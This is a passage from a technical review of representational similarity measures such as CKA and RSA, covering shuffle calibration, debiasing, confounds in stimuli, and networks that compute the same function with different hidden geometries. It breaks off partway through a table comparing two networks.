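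### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both artefacts by estimating the chance score from the data:

1. Calculate the score with the stimuli correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each pattern in X now goes with the response to a random stimulus, and recalculate the score. Both systems keep their width, variances and internal geometry.
3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 200 times.
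4. Put the original score and the 200 shuffled scores in order. For a 5% error rate, the threshold τ is the 191st lowest of the 201.
5. Convert the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace negative results with 0.

If the raw CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52, the calibrated score is 0.08/0.48 = 0.17. A perfect score stays at 1. The p-value is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original, plus 1, divided by 201.

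When researchers report the best layer pair, their calibration also has to account for the search across pairs. In each of 200 rounds, they apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recalculate the scores for all pairs and record the highest. They set the threshold from these 200 maxima.

Using a different shuffle for each layer would also break the relationships between layers of the same network. The chance scores would then be less correlated than in the real comparison, so their maximum would tend to be too high and the test could miss real similarity. Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum can produce false positives, because with 144 pairs, about seven would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

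Gröger and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with 128 to 4,096 stimuli and 128 to 2,048 units, using 200 shuffles. Unrelated representations passed the threshold at most 5% of the time, and calibrated scores stayed at 0 for both normal and heavy-tailed noise. When the researchers added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with its strength. The raw best-layer score was higher with 128 layers than with 2, but the calibrated best-layer score did not change with depth.

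The guarantee assumes that every pairing of the stimuli is equally likely if the systems are unrelated. Stimuli that come in groups, such as several frames from each video, can violate this assumption. Researchers then need to restrict the shuffles, for example by shuffling stimuli only within their group.

### Debiased CKA and missing neurons

CKA also has an analytical correction. The numerator of CKA sums over pairs of stimuli, including each stimulus paired with itself. The inner product of a pattern with itself is never negative, so these self-pairs raise the score even when the systems are unrelated. Debiased CKA leaves them out and adjusts the centring to match. It averages about 0 for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. In tests by Gröger and colleagues, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

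The correction makes a large difference for brain data. Murphy and colleagues compared two vision networks with fMRI recordings from three people, using 720 object images. Standard CKA was only slightly higher for correctly paired images than for shuffled ones, and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) there was no difference. Debiased CKA was about 0 for all the shuffled data. For correctly paired images, it was positive with fMRI, mainly in early visual areas, but still about 0 with MEG.

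Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA responds partly to a general pattern in brain activity that appears whichever image is shown. Effective dimension seems a simpler explanation. Shuffling the images does not change γ for either system, and the chance level depends only on γ and the number of stimuli.

Debiased CKA can still be too *low* when an experiment records few neurons. Chun and colleagues show that recording Q_x and Q_y neurons multiplies the true value by about

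1 / √((1 + (γ_x − 1)/Q_x)(1 + (γ_y − 1)/Q_y)).

If two perfectly aligned populations each have 300 effective dimensions and we record 200 neurons from each, the debiased CKA between the samples will be about 0.40 instead of 1. The error arises because the denominator compares each sample with itself, and so includes every neuron paired with itself, while the numerator compares two samples that have no neurons in common.

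Tests on random matrices can be misleading because, as Chun and colleagues point out, the error in debiased CKA multiplies the true value, so it shrinks every value except 0. Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA stays at 0 for unrelated matrices of any width and concluded that the number of neurons no longer affects the score, but their result doesn't rule out an effect on nonzero values.

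Their own estimator also removes the pairs of identical neurons. They tested it on macaque recordings by splitting the electrodes in one brain area into two groups, whose true CKA should be 1. The new estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the older estimates were far too low. Between two monkeys, the new estimate was about 0.6 for the early visual area V1, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for IT cortex. A model that scores 0.3 against IT may therefore match one monkey about as well as another monkey does.

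Shuffling cannot correct this error, because it estimates only the chance score. *Centered Kernel Distance* makes a similar criticism of shuffled baselines, that they do not correct for biased sampling of stimuli or neurons. It also shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all, because of the division by the two norms. The proposed alternative is to skip the division and take the average squared difference between the two systems' centred inner products, over all pairs of stimuli. This quantity does have an unbiased estimator. The estimator becomes more precise as

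1/n + 1/Q_x + 1/Q_y

falls, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the stimuli are. Adding neurons therefore helps little if the number of stimuli is the main limit. The disadvantage is that the result depends on the overall scale of activity, which CKA ignores.

### A few dominant stimuli

A single unusual stimulus can change CKA drastically. Davari and colleagues compared a representation with a copy in which some of the points had moved a long way in one direction. If only one of n points moves, linear CKA approaches

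r√γ / (n − 1)

as the distance grows, where r is the point's original squared distance from the centre divided by the average. With 10,000 stimuli, 50 effective dimensions and r = 1, the limit is 0.0007, even though 9,999 of the points have not moved. The next layer of a network might not be affected at all, since it can ignore the shift by giving that direction no weight.

Outliers can also raise the score. If one image lies far from all the others in both systems, it dominates both sets of inner products, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of the other images. Davari and colleagues cite a real case from Nguyen and colleagues, who traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points.

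Calibration does not solve this problem. Shuffling separates the two outliers, which lowers the shuffled scores, so the original score passes easily. Researchers can instead check whether the score stays high when they remove the most extreme stimuli. They can also report mKNN, which a single image affects little.

### Optimising the score itself

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* tests whether a high score guarantees that two systems carry the same information about a task. The researchers started with random noise in the same format as a set of neural recordings from monkeys, and adjusted it step by step until a chosen score was close to 1. As the score rose, they measured how well a linear classifier could read the task variables from the adjusted data.

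In one of the five datasets, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. Even when CKA was close to 1, the classifier identified which feature they had to attend to less accurately than it did from the real recordings. The same happened with linear regression without a penalty or held-out data. With an angular version of Procrustes, the classifier matched its accuracy on the recordings at a score just above 0.5 in one dataset, but only at more than 0.8 in another.

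CKA can miss task information because it squares the variance of each principal component. If noise replaces component k, the scores fall to about

CKA: (sum of the other λᵢ²) / (sum of all λᵢ²)

Procrustes, after scaling to norm 1: (sum of the other λᵢ) / (sum of all λᵢ).

By these formulas, replacing shape with noise in system C leaves CKA at 0.9999 and Procrustes at 0.99. The angular version of Procrustes, which is more sensitive to small losses near the top of the scale, falls to 0.91. When pairs of scores were optimised together on one dataset, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. Procrustes is therefore the more demanding test, though it is still worth checking directly whether the task variables can be decoded.

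Noise tuned to a score is an extreme case, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only to recognise objects to end up like it. But Davari and colleagues also raised and lowered the CKA of working networks with little change in the networks' behaviour. Some researchers use CKA as a training objective. Murphy and colleagues describe one study that trained networks to match monkey IT cortex in this way, which made them behave more like humans and resist adversarial images better. Those improvements are much stronger evidence that the training worked than the higher CKA, which the training directly optimised.

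### Rejecting "no relation"

A calibrated score above 0 means the correct pairing of stimuli gives a higher score than random pairings usually do. This is a weak result for two systems that saw the same images, since their responses will almost always have something in common. All 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues tested passed at the 5% level. Most had the lowest p-value possible with 500 shuffles, on both global and local scores. Their conclusions about convergence therefore depend on the size of the calibrated scores and how it changes with model scale.

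Two systems can get a high similarity score without having learned anything. In an example from Chun and colleagues, each unit is a random weighted sum of the same inputs. Two populations with independently chosen weights have a true CKA of 1, because with enough units both preserve the geometry of the inputs. Gröger and colleagues found calibrated scores of 0 when they passed shared inputs through unrelated random networks, but Chun and colleagues' example shows that this result is not guaranteed. To find out whether training or a particular architecture explains a match, researchers need to compare the score with that of an untrained network or the raw pixels.

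## Different features, same geometry

Two systems can have a higher similarity score than shuffled data, raw pixels and untrained networks give, even if they respond to different properties of the stimuli. Suppose each system has one unit. The colour system outputs 0 for red pictures and 1 for green ones, and the shape system outputs 0 for circles and 1 for squares. If we show them two red circles and two green squares, both output 0, 0, 1 and 1, so RSA and CKA are both 1. If we instead show them a red circle, a green circle, a red square and a green square, CKA falls to 0 and RSA to −0.5. The systems haven't changed, but the scores fall because colour and shape always change together in the first set of pictures and vary independently in the second.

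A property is an ordinary confound if it identifies a stimulus's category as reliably as the property of interest does. Dujmović and colleagues are concerned with *second-order confounds*, which also reproduce the distances between categories. Suppose one property has the values 1, 2 and 9 for cats, dogs and ships, and a second has the values 5, 1 and 3. Either property identifies the category, but cats and dogs are the closest pair on the first and the farthest apart on the second, so the RSA score would be low. If the second property had the values 2, 3 and 8, it would be a second-order confound. In the example Dujmović and colleagues give, balloons and light bulbs are alike in both gloss and shape, and dogs differ from them in both, so a system that registers only gloss could have nearly the same geometry as one that registers only shape.

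They ran four studies to test how much such confounds can raise a score, starting with simple mathematical functions and ending with human brain data.

### Two known functions

In the simplest study, each stimulus is a point with two coordinates. A kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two stimuli's representations directly from the stimuli. One system has a radial-basis kernel and the other a cosine kernel:

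κ₁(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

κ₂(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

The radial-basis kernel depends only on the distance between the two points, and σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The cosine kernel depends only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin. The cosine system represents every stimulus as a point on a circle of radius 1, whereas the radial-basis system needs infinitely many dimensions to represent the stimuli.

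The researchers made two datasets, each with 50 points scattered around each of two centres.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | (1, 1) and (8, 8) |
| Distance between centres | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Cosine of the angle between centres | 0.25 | 1 |

In dataset A, points from the same cluster are close together and lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. With σ = 3, for example, the radial-basis kernel typically gives about 0.9 for two points in the same cluster, and it gives 0.004 for the two centres. The corresponding values for the cosine kernel are about 0.99 and 0.25. Both kernels therefore separate the clusters, and their tables of inner products correlate strongly. In dataset B, the centres are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. The radial-basis kernel still separates the clusters but the cosine kernel does not,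 so the correlation is low.

Dujmović and colleagues name two effects. In the *mimic effect*, systems that transform their inputs through very different functions have similar geometries. In the *modulation effect*, two different systems have similar geometries for one set of inputs and dissimilar geometries for another. The colour and shape systems above show both effects. The researchers chose the kernels and datasets to produce these results, so the study proves only that both effects are possible.

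### A network that reads one pixel

The next study used VGG-16, a standard vision network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. The researchers started from a copy of the network with weights from ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10. They then built a confound to match it:

1. They measured the distances between the ten categories in the network's last convolutional layer.
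2. They searched for ten pixel positions, one per category, whose distances from each other had a rank correlation of more than 0.90 with the category distances. If the network's patterns for cats and dogs were close, for example, the cat pixel and the dog pixel would be close too.
3. They added the matching pixel to every photograph and trained another copy of VGG-16 on the altered photographs.

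For comparison, they trained more networks with pixels placed so that the distances between them were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances. They used ten different placements for each of the three conditions.

All the pixel networks classified the altered photographs perfectly and did no better than chance on the originals. The normal network was equally accurate on both, so it ignored the pixel and used different features from the pixel networks. But on the altered photographs, RSA scores between the normal network and the networks with matched positions approached the ceiling, which is about the score two normally trained networks would get. Scores were much lower for the other two placements. On the original photographs, they were low for all three.

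Shared visual features are unlikely to explain the high score, because they would have produced one wherever the pixels were, and also on photographs without pixels. The pixel networks also started from ImageNet weights, so they may have kept ordinary visual features in the last convolutional layer, with only the final classifier relying on the pixel.

### Matching monkey and human IT cortex

Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the normal network with recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The researchers placed a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels on each image, since the networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few images. They chose the eight patch positions to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' neural activity, and again made uncorrelated and negatively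 correlated versions. The patch networks learned from 2,432 images, starting from random weights so that none of their features came from ImageNet.

When all 3,200 images contained the patches, the networks with matched patches scored as high on RSA with macaque IT as an ImageNet-trained network that had learned from the unmodified images. Networks with other patch placements scored significantly lower. When the images had no patches, all the patch networks had low RSA scores, and the matched networks' classification accuracy was around chance.

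The monkeys never saw the patches. The researchers copied the geometry of IT into the patch positions, and the networks preserved it. The main comparison also used only 28 distances, one for each pair of categories, although the distances between individual images gave similar results. The result is good evidence that a network can match IT on RSA while relying on something trivial, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary datasets contain such a confound.

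The last study comes closer to ordinary datasets because the placement used no brain data. The images came from the set that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had used to compare models with human IT. They fall into six categories: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, and natural and artificial inanimate objects. The researchers placed one pixel per category by hand to reflect the hierarchy of these categories, with the animate pixels closer to each other than to the inanimate ones, and the two face pixels closer to each other than to the body pixels. They made five such arrangements, and others with random positions. They trained the networks on 818 images and showed them another 92, then compared the networks' responses to those 92 with fMRI data from human IT.

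The networks with hierarchical pixels matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, while those with random pixels scored significantly lower. Many natural properties could follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats, for instance, resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that inferring a shared mechanism from a high RSA score is an error that is "not just possible but also probable". That conclusion is stronger than their evidence, because they put the hierarchy into the pixels deliberately. They later acknowledge that their findings do not show whether such confounds explain any published result.

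The score in this study reflects a real similarity in geometry, since human IT and the pixel networks both separate animate from inanimate things. The 92 images give 4,186 pairwise distances, but a network that responded only to the pixel could produce at most 15 different nonzero values, one for each pair of categories. If such a network matches human IT as well as a normal one, much of the normal network's score may also come from broad category differences, and little from how it distinguishes one face from another.

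Some philosophers hold that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, called holism, two systems with the same geometry represent the same things by definition, whichever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even a holist must account for the modulation effect, because holism would imply that two systems can share representations on one set of images and not on another. Holism also leaves the question about mechanism unanswered, since the geometry alone does not show whether the visual system recognises objects by gloss or by shape.

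### Equivalent codes that look different

A stimulus set can also make two equivalent systems look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this using equally likely directions on a circle as stimuli. The set is symmetric because rotating every direction by the same angle leaves the set unchanged.

Four neurons encode the direction. Their preferred directions are 90° apart, starting at an angle φ. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or 0 if the cosine is negative. We can compare the patterns for stimuli at 0° and 90°:

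1. If φ = 0°, each stimulus coincides with one neuron's preferred direction and activates only that neuron. The patterns are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and their inner product is 0.
2. If φ = 45°, each stimulus lies midway between two preferred directions. The patterns are (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). They share the first neuron, so their inner product is 0.5.
3. For any φ between 0° and 90°, the patterns are (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0), and their inner product is sin φ cos φ.

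Every pattern has length 1, so the squared distance between these two stimuli is 2 − 2 sin φ cos φ, which falls from 2 to 1 as φ goes from 0° to 45°. Opposite directions never activate the same neuron, so their squared distance stays at 2. For stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the CKA between the codes with φ = 0° and φ = 45° is √(2/3), or about 0.82. A Pearson-based RSA score is undefined for these two codes because all six distances are equal when φ = 0°.

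Yet φ makes no difference to what the code can do. A weighted sum of the four responses recovers the stimulus exactly for any φ, as long as the output weights turn with the preferred directions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that φ also makes no difference for any task that treats all directions alike, even with noisy neurons, provided the noise depends on the stimulus only through the neurons' responses. Changing φ turns the stimuli relative to the neurons, and the threshold at 0 then changes which neurons respond together. CKA and Euclidean RSA are unaffected by rotations of the activity patterns, but changing φ does not rotate those patterns.

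The effect shrinks as neurons are added. If each neuron responds to half the circle and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the normalised inner product varies by at most

(2/n) tan(π/n),

which is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.025 for sixteen. It stays larger if the neurons have narrower tuning. Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In one simulation, 15 units ended up sharing just four preferred directions.

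The researchers also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. CKA between pairs of networks fell as their difference in φ grew (correlation −0.91), but φ had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images (correlation 0.03). If some directions matter more than others for a task, as when objects are usually upright, φ does affect performance, so a difference in geometry may reflect a difference in function.

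This result limits an argument in an earlier version of Dujmović and colleagues' *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (2022). That version says that RSA may mislead researchers who use it to select a model but works for rejecting one, since any mechanistically correct model must reproduce the similarity structure. On a symmetric stimulus set, though, a model could encode the stimuli in the same way as the brain, differ only in φ, and still get a lower score. Comparing several animals on the same stimuli would show whether they differ from each other in this way.

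### Are natural confounds this strong?

The photographs that neuroscientists normally use have no diagnostic pixel hidden in them. With ten categories, a confound has to reproduce 45 pairwise distances, and an unrelated property would almost never do so by accident. This is a good reply to the first three studies, which relied on a computer search or on chosen functions. It is a weaker reply to the hierarchy study, because natural properties are often related. Animals tend to share shapes, textures and backgrounds, so a property that follows those groupings reproduces many of the distances at once. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), a later workshop paper, argues that such confounds "likely exist" in current datasets.

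Very simple properties can achieve competitive scores in early visual areas. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), a single brightness value per image matched V1 as well as an untrained network did. This does not show that the network was just measuring brightness, because matching scores are no better evidence of a shared feature when that feature is simple. Follow-up experiments ruled out brightness as the reason the network comparisons changed with image size.

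In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) tested how image backgrounds, which had not been added for this test, affect predictions of activity in IT cortex. They used the same macaque recordings as the patch study, made while the monkeys viewed objects on random backgrounds, and fitted a linear regression from each of four networks to the neurons. They then took 168 pairs of images showing the same object from the same viewpoint on different backgrounds. Each network received either the image the monkey had seen (the control condition) or the other image in the pair (the swap condition). The swap reduced linear predictivity by more than half.

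A benchmark for object recognition should not depend so much on the background, so the experiment shows that the score measures more than object recognition. But it does not demonstrate a mimic effect. The monkeys saw the backgrounds too, and if IT neurons respond to them, even a perfect model of IT would make worse predictions when given images with the wrong background. The drop could therefore come from a feature that the networks and the monkeys share. Showing a mimic effect in these data would require evidence that the networks and the neurons respond to different properties of the images, and Malhotra and Bowers only suggest that this may be so for texture and shape.

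No one yet knows how often second-order confounds explain high scores with IT. The reply is right that the planted examples do not settle this, but it gives no grounds for assuming that such confounds rarely explain them.

### Ranking models

Another reply is that RSA is a way to choose between models, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* presents it, so it does not have to show that any of them is correct. Researchers compare the models' RSA scores on many random resamples of the stimuli and subjects to assess whether the ranking should hold for new stimuli and subjects. In simulations with deep networks, where the researchers knew which model had generated the data, the conclusions generalised correctly.

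Ranking models with RSA works if the models predict different distances. In the macaque study, RSA correctly ranks the normal network above one that reads patches in uncorrelated positions, but it cannot distinguish the normal network from one that reads matched patches. Resampling the stimuli doesn't help, because it estimates what would happen with more stimuli of the same kind. If shape and texture are correlated in the population of photographs, they will be correlated in new photographs too, and a model that uses the wrong feature will keep its rank.

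In practice, the models being ranked often have similar scores. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* used RSA to compare human inferior temporal (IT) cortex with nine networks of 8 to 201 layers. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues cite it as evidence that networks with different designs and training objectives predict the brain about equally well.

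*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested whether the best-fitting model is the right one. The researchers used each of several models to simulate judgements about triplets of images, then checked whether their evaluation identified the model that had produced them. It identified the correct model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets. The data were behavioural, so this figure does not carry over to RSA with neural recordings, but the same kind of test would be a sensible precaution there.

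The ranking of networks can also depend on technical choices. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces one disagreement to an activity profile common to all trials. The intercept of a ridge regression absorbs this profile, but RSA with correlation distance does not remove it. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* reports that trained networks did worse relative to untrained ones at V1 when the test images had a higher resolution than the training images. A ranking is more credible if it holds for a second dataset and another reasonable normalisation, and if the top network also outperforms simple measures of brightness and contrast.

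### Stimuli that pull features apart

Adding images makes a similarity estimate more precise and allows finer distinctions within categories, but it reduces confounding only if the extra images include enough exceptions to the usual correlation between features, such as glossy dogs. For two systems with one unit each, linear CKA equals the squared correlation between the units. If a texture unit and a shape unit correlate at 0.9 across natural photographs, CKA will be about 0.81 with a hundred photographs and almost exactly 0.81 with a million. The same limit applies to the 907 images Mehta and Bonner used, which all eight of their subjects had seen. Those images give 410,871 distances, about a hundred times as many as the 92 images in the hierarchy study give.

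Researchers can also try to remove a confound statistically. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts CKA for the similarities among the inputs. Before the adjustment, two networks with random weights scored 0.99, while a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it scored 0.95. Afterwards, the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72, the expected order. But the method can correct only for similarities the researcher has measured. One altered pixel hardly changes how similar two photographs are overall, so the adjustment would leave most of the pixel's effect in place. Cross-validation doesn't help either, because the held-out images contain the same confound.

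The modulation effect suggests that a better test would compare systems on many kinds of images. Two identical systems will match on any stimuli, apart from noise, so high scores across many kinds of images are much stronger evidence than a high score on one. Bowers and colleagues cite work by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who found much lower RSA scores between networks and human visual cortex for unfamiliar objects, and after changing images in ways motivated by theories of vision. Such a drop is evidence of a difference that was not apparent with the original images. Researchers should still compare the lower score with the noise ceiling for the new images, because if those images are more alike, noise makes up a larger share of the measured distances.

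The most direct remedy is to vary the suspected features independently, as the four coloured shapes do. An experimenter who suspects gloss could show glossy and matt versions of every shape, then calculate the distances expected if only gloss mattered and if only shape mattered. RSA can compare both sets of distances with those measured in the brain, and the result is easy to interpret because the two hypotheses now make different predictions. For models that are too complex to describe by a few features, researchers can synthesise images for which the models make different predictions.

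This remedy works for the features the experimenter varies. Crossing ten properties with two values each takes 1,024 images. Fewer are enough if the properties only need to be uncorrelated, but the experimenter still has to identify those properties. Bowers and colleagues quote the vision scientists Rust and Movshon, who argued in 2005 that natural image statistics are too complex and poorly understood for well-controlled experiments, so artificial stimuli are preferable. Simple stimuli make confounds easier to find, but a match on coloured shapes may not extend to photographs. Manipulated photographs are a reasonable compromise. Malhotra and Bowers could separate objects from backgrounds because the dataset already showed each object in the same pose on several backgrounds, but they had no similar way to separate shape from texture with that dataset.

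## Same function with different representations

Two networks can give identical outputs for every possible input and still get a low or middling similarity score, because a later layer can compensate for a change in the geometry of an earlier one. Such a score therefore doesn't show that the networks compute different functions.

### Changing the hidden layer without changing the output

The simplest example is a network with two layers of weights and no thresholds. It turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the hidden activity into an output:

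y = W₂W₁x.

As Kornblith and colleagues noted, the next layer can undo any invertible change Q in the hidden activity:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

The hidden activity becomes Qh, but the output stays the same.

Suppose the inputs are the four coloured shapes, coded as in system A from the earlier examples, and the network has to output the colour and shape values unchanged. If W₁ and W₂ are identity matrices, the hidden layer uses the same code as system A. Now let Q have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The first hidden unit then carries colour plus shape, and the readout subtracts the second unit from it to recover colour.

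| Picture | Original hidden layer | New hidden layer | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Green circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Green square | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

The squared distance between the green circle and the red square falls from 2, the largest in the original layer, to 1, the smallest in the new one. RSA between the two layers is 0.50 and CKA is 0.80. Linear predictivity without a penalty is still 1 in both directions, because Q is invertible. CKA can fall further in larger layers. If the original layer has d uncorrelated units with equal variance, some choices of Q bring CKA close to 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 units.

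Two networks can also have the same representations but compute different functions. If we keep W₁ and change W₂ so that the network outputs colour minus shape, the hidden layer doesn't change, so every similarity score is perfect.

### Four types of solution

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives a formula for every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error of such a network, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. It distinguishes four types of solution by what else the weights minimise. In the table, H is the hidden activity for all the training inputs.

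| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary, free to drift |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary, free to drift |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

The least-squares condition constrains only the product W₂W₁, which Q does not change, so the hidden layer's geometry can vary. The two minimum-norm conditions constrain each layer separately. In our example, the squared weights add up to 4 for the original network, 6 for the new one and 102 for a network whose hidden layer is system C, with its tenfold stretch. The lowest possible total is 4, and every rotation of the original hidden layer achieves it. Minimum-norm networks can therefore differ in the responses of single units but not in the distances between stimuli.

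Braun and colleagues showed how freely the geometry can vary, using a task with 16 items, such as a pea, that belong to nested categories. They found a least-squares solution whose matrix of hidden activity forms a picture of an elephant. The network still gave the correct categories for every item, but the distances between its hidden representations did not reflect the hierarchy. The distances did reflect the hierarchy in the minimum representation-norm solution. In the minimum weight-norm solution, they reflected a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities between the random input codes.

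Braun and colleagues then tested how similarity scores change as the weights move randomly among solutions of one type. The networks had 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, and learned four random examples. When a comparison involved a least-squares network, RSA rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. RSA stayed constant between minimum-norm networks, but a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network did not match perfectly even if they computed the same function.

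Linear predictivity depended more on the type of solution than on the function. Among pairs of networks with different functions, it was highest when a least-squares network was the predictor. Among pairs with the same function, it was lowest when a minimum-norm network predicted a least-squares one, because the least-squares networks kept input information irrelevant to the task and the minimum-norm networks had discarded it. Scoring the fits on the same four inputs made high values easy to obtain, but the problem is more general, since a linear layer that keeps all of its input can predict any other linear layer that receives the same input, whatever either network later computes.

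These results also bear on representational drift, in which neural responses to the same stimulus change over time while behaviour stays stable. In the simulations, a linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the network's own output had not changed. Drift in a brain area is therefore weak evidence that its function has changed. Measuring the distances between responses to different stimuli would show whether the change could be a rotation.

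Most networks apply a threshold to each hidden unit, which rules out most choices of Q, but other changes still leave the output the same. Examples include doubling a unit's incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights, and adding units with no outgoing weights. Braun and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using 1,024 hidden units with thresholds at 0. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. Because they searched for these weights deliberately, the result proves that such solutions exist, but not that ordinary training finds them.

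### What noise and training select

Although many geometries can support the same function, trained networks often have similar ones. Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to noise in the weights explains this. Errors in W₂ multiply the hidden activity H, and errors in W₁ pass through W₂ to the output. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error therefore grows with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², which minimum representation-norm solutions minimise.

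Noise in the *inputs* passes through the whole network, so the damage depends only on W₂W₁ and is the same for every Q. Good performance on new data does not favour a particular geometry in these networks either. In the MNIST networks, noise in the weights increased the error faster after the researchers rescaled units or added unused ones. Duplicating every unit did less harm, because the noise partly averaged out.

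Ordinary training may favour some geometries too. In stochastic gradient descent, a network's weights change in small steps, each based on a few random training examples. This acts approximately like a penalty on the average squared size of the gradient. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study linear networks placed between fixed invertible layers. Almost all minimum-error solutions have unaligned representations, for the same reason as in our 2 × 2 example. But the minimum-error solutions with the smallest penalty are perfectly aligned, meaning that any layer of one network matches any layer of another up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive differently coded inputs.

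The two explanations are closely related. In a two-layer linear network whose remaining errors are random noise with equal variance on every output, the gradient penalty is a weighted sum of ‖H‖² and ‖W₂‖², so it selects the same geometry as weight noise. The alignment proof also requires the remaining errors to be independent of the inputs, and Ziyin and Chuang point out that alignment fails otherwise.

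*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) proves that weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, leads to representations that are not universal. Minimum weight-norm solutions still have a unique geometry, but only for a given set of training inputs. If two networks receive the same information in different codes, weight decay can give them different geometries. Recoding the inputs with an invertible matrix does not change the geometry of a minimum representation-norm solution.

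A low score is therefore more informative when both systems face similar constraints. If these results carry over to nonlinear networks, two networks trained in the same way on the same data should have similar geometries, so a mismatch would need explaining. A mismatch between a network and a brain could arise just because they learned different solutions to the same task. Synaptic noise might push brains towards something like the minimum representation-norm solution, but nobody has shown that it does.

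### Strong features and weak ones

Even within one network, features that matter equally to the output can take up very different shares of the representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits, each through its own output unit. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks reported both features perfectly on held-out strings.

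The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, a network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but it stayed at chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four.

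Learning order explained part of the gap, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it but did not close it. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. But simpler features did not always dominate. Some image networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour more easily.

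Because CKA squares variances, a tenfold gap in variance gives the easy feature about a hundred times the influence of the hard one. RSA was also misleading. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy one, and very different from networks trained on only the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features. The scores mainly reflected the dominant feature rather than everything the networks computed.

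Networks can compute the same hard feature using different representations. Suppose the task is to output 1 if a picture is green or square but not both. One network has a unit for "green or square" and a unit for "green and square", and subtracts the second from the first. Another has a unit for green circles and a unit for red squares, and adds them.

| Picture | Correct output | Subtracting network | Adding network |
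|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Green circle | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red square | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Green square | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

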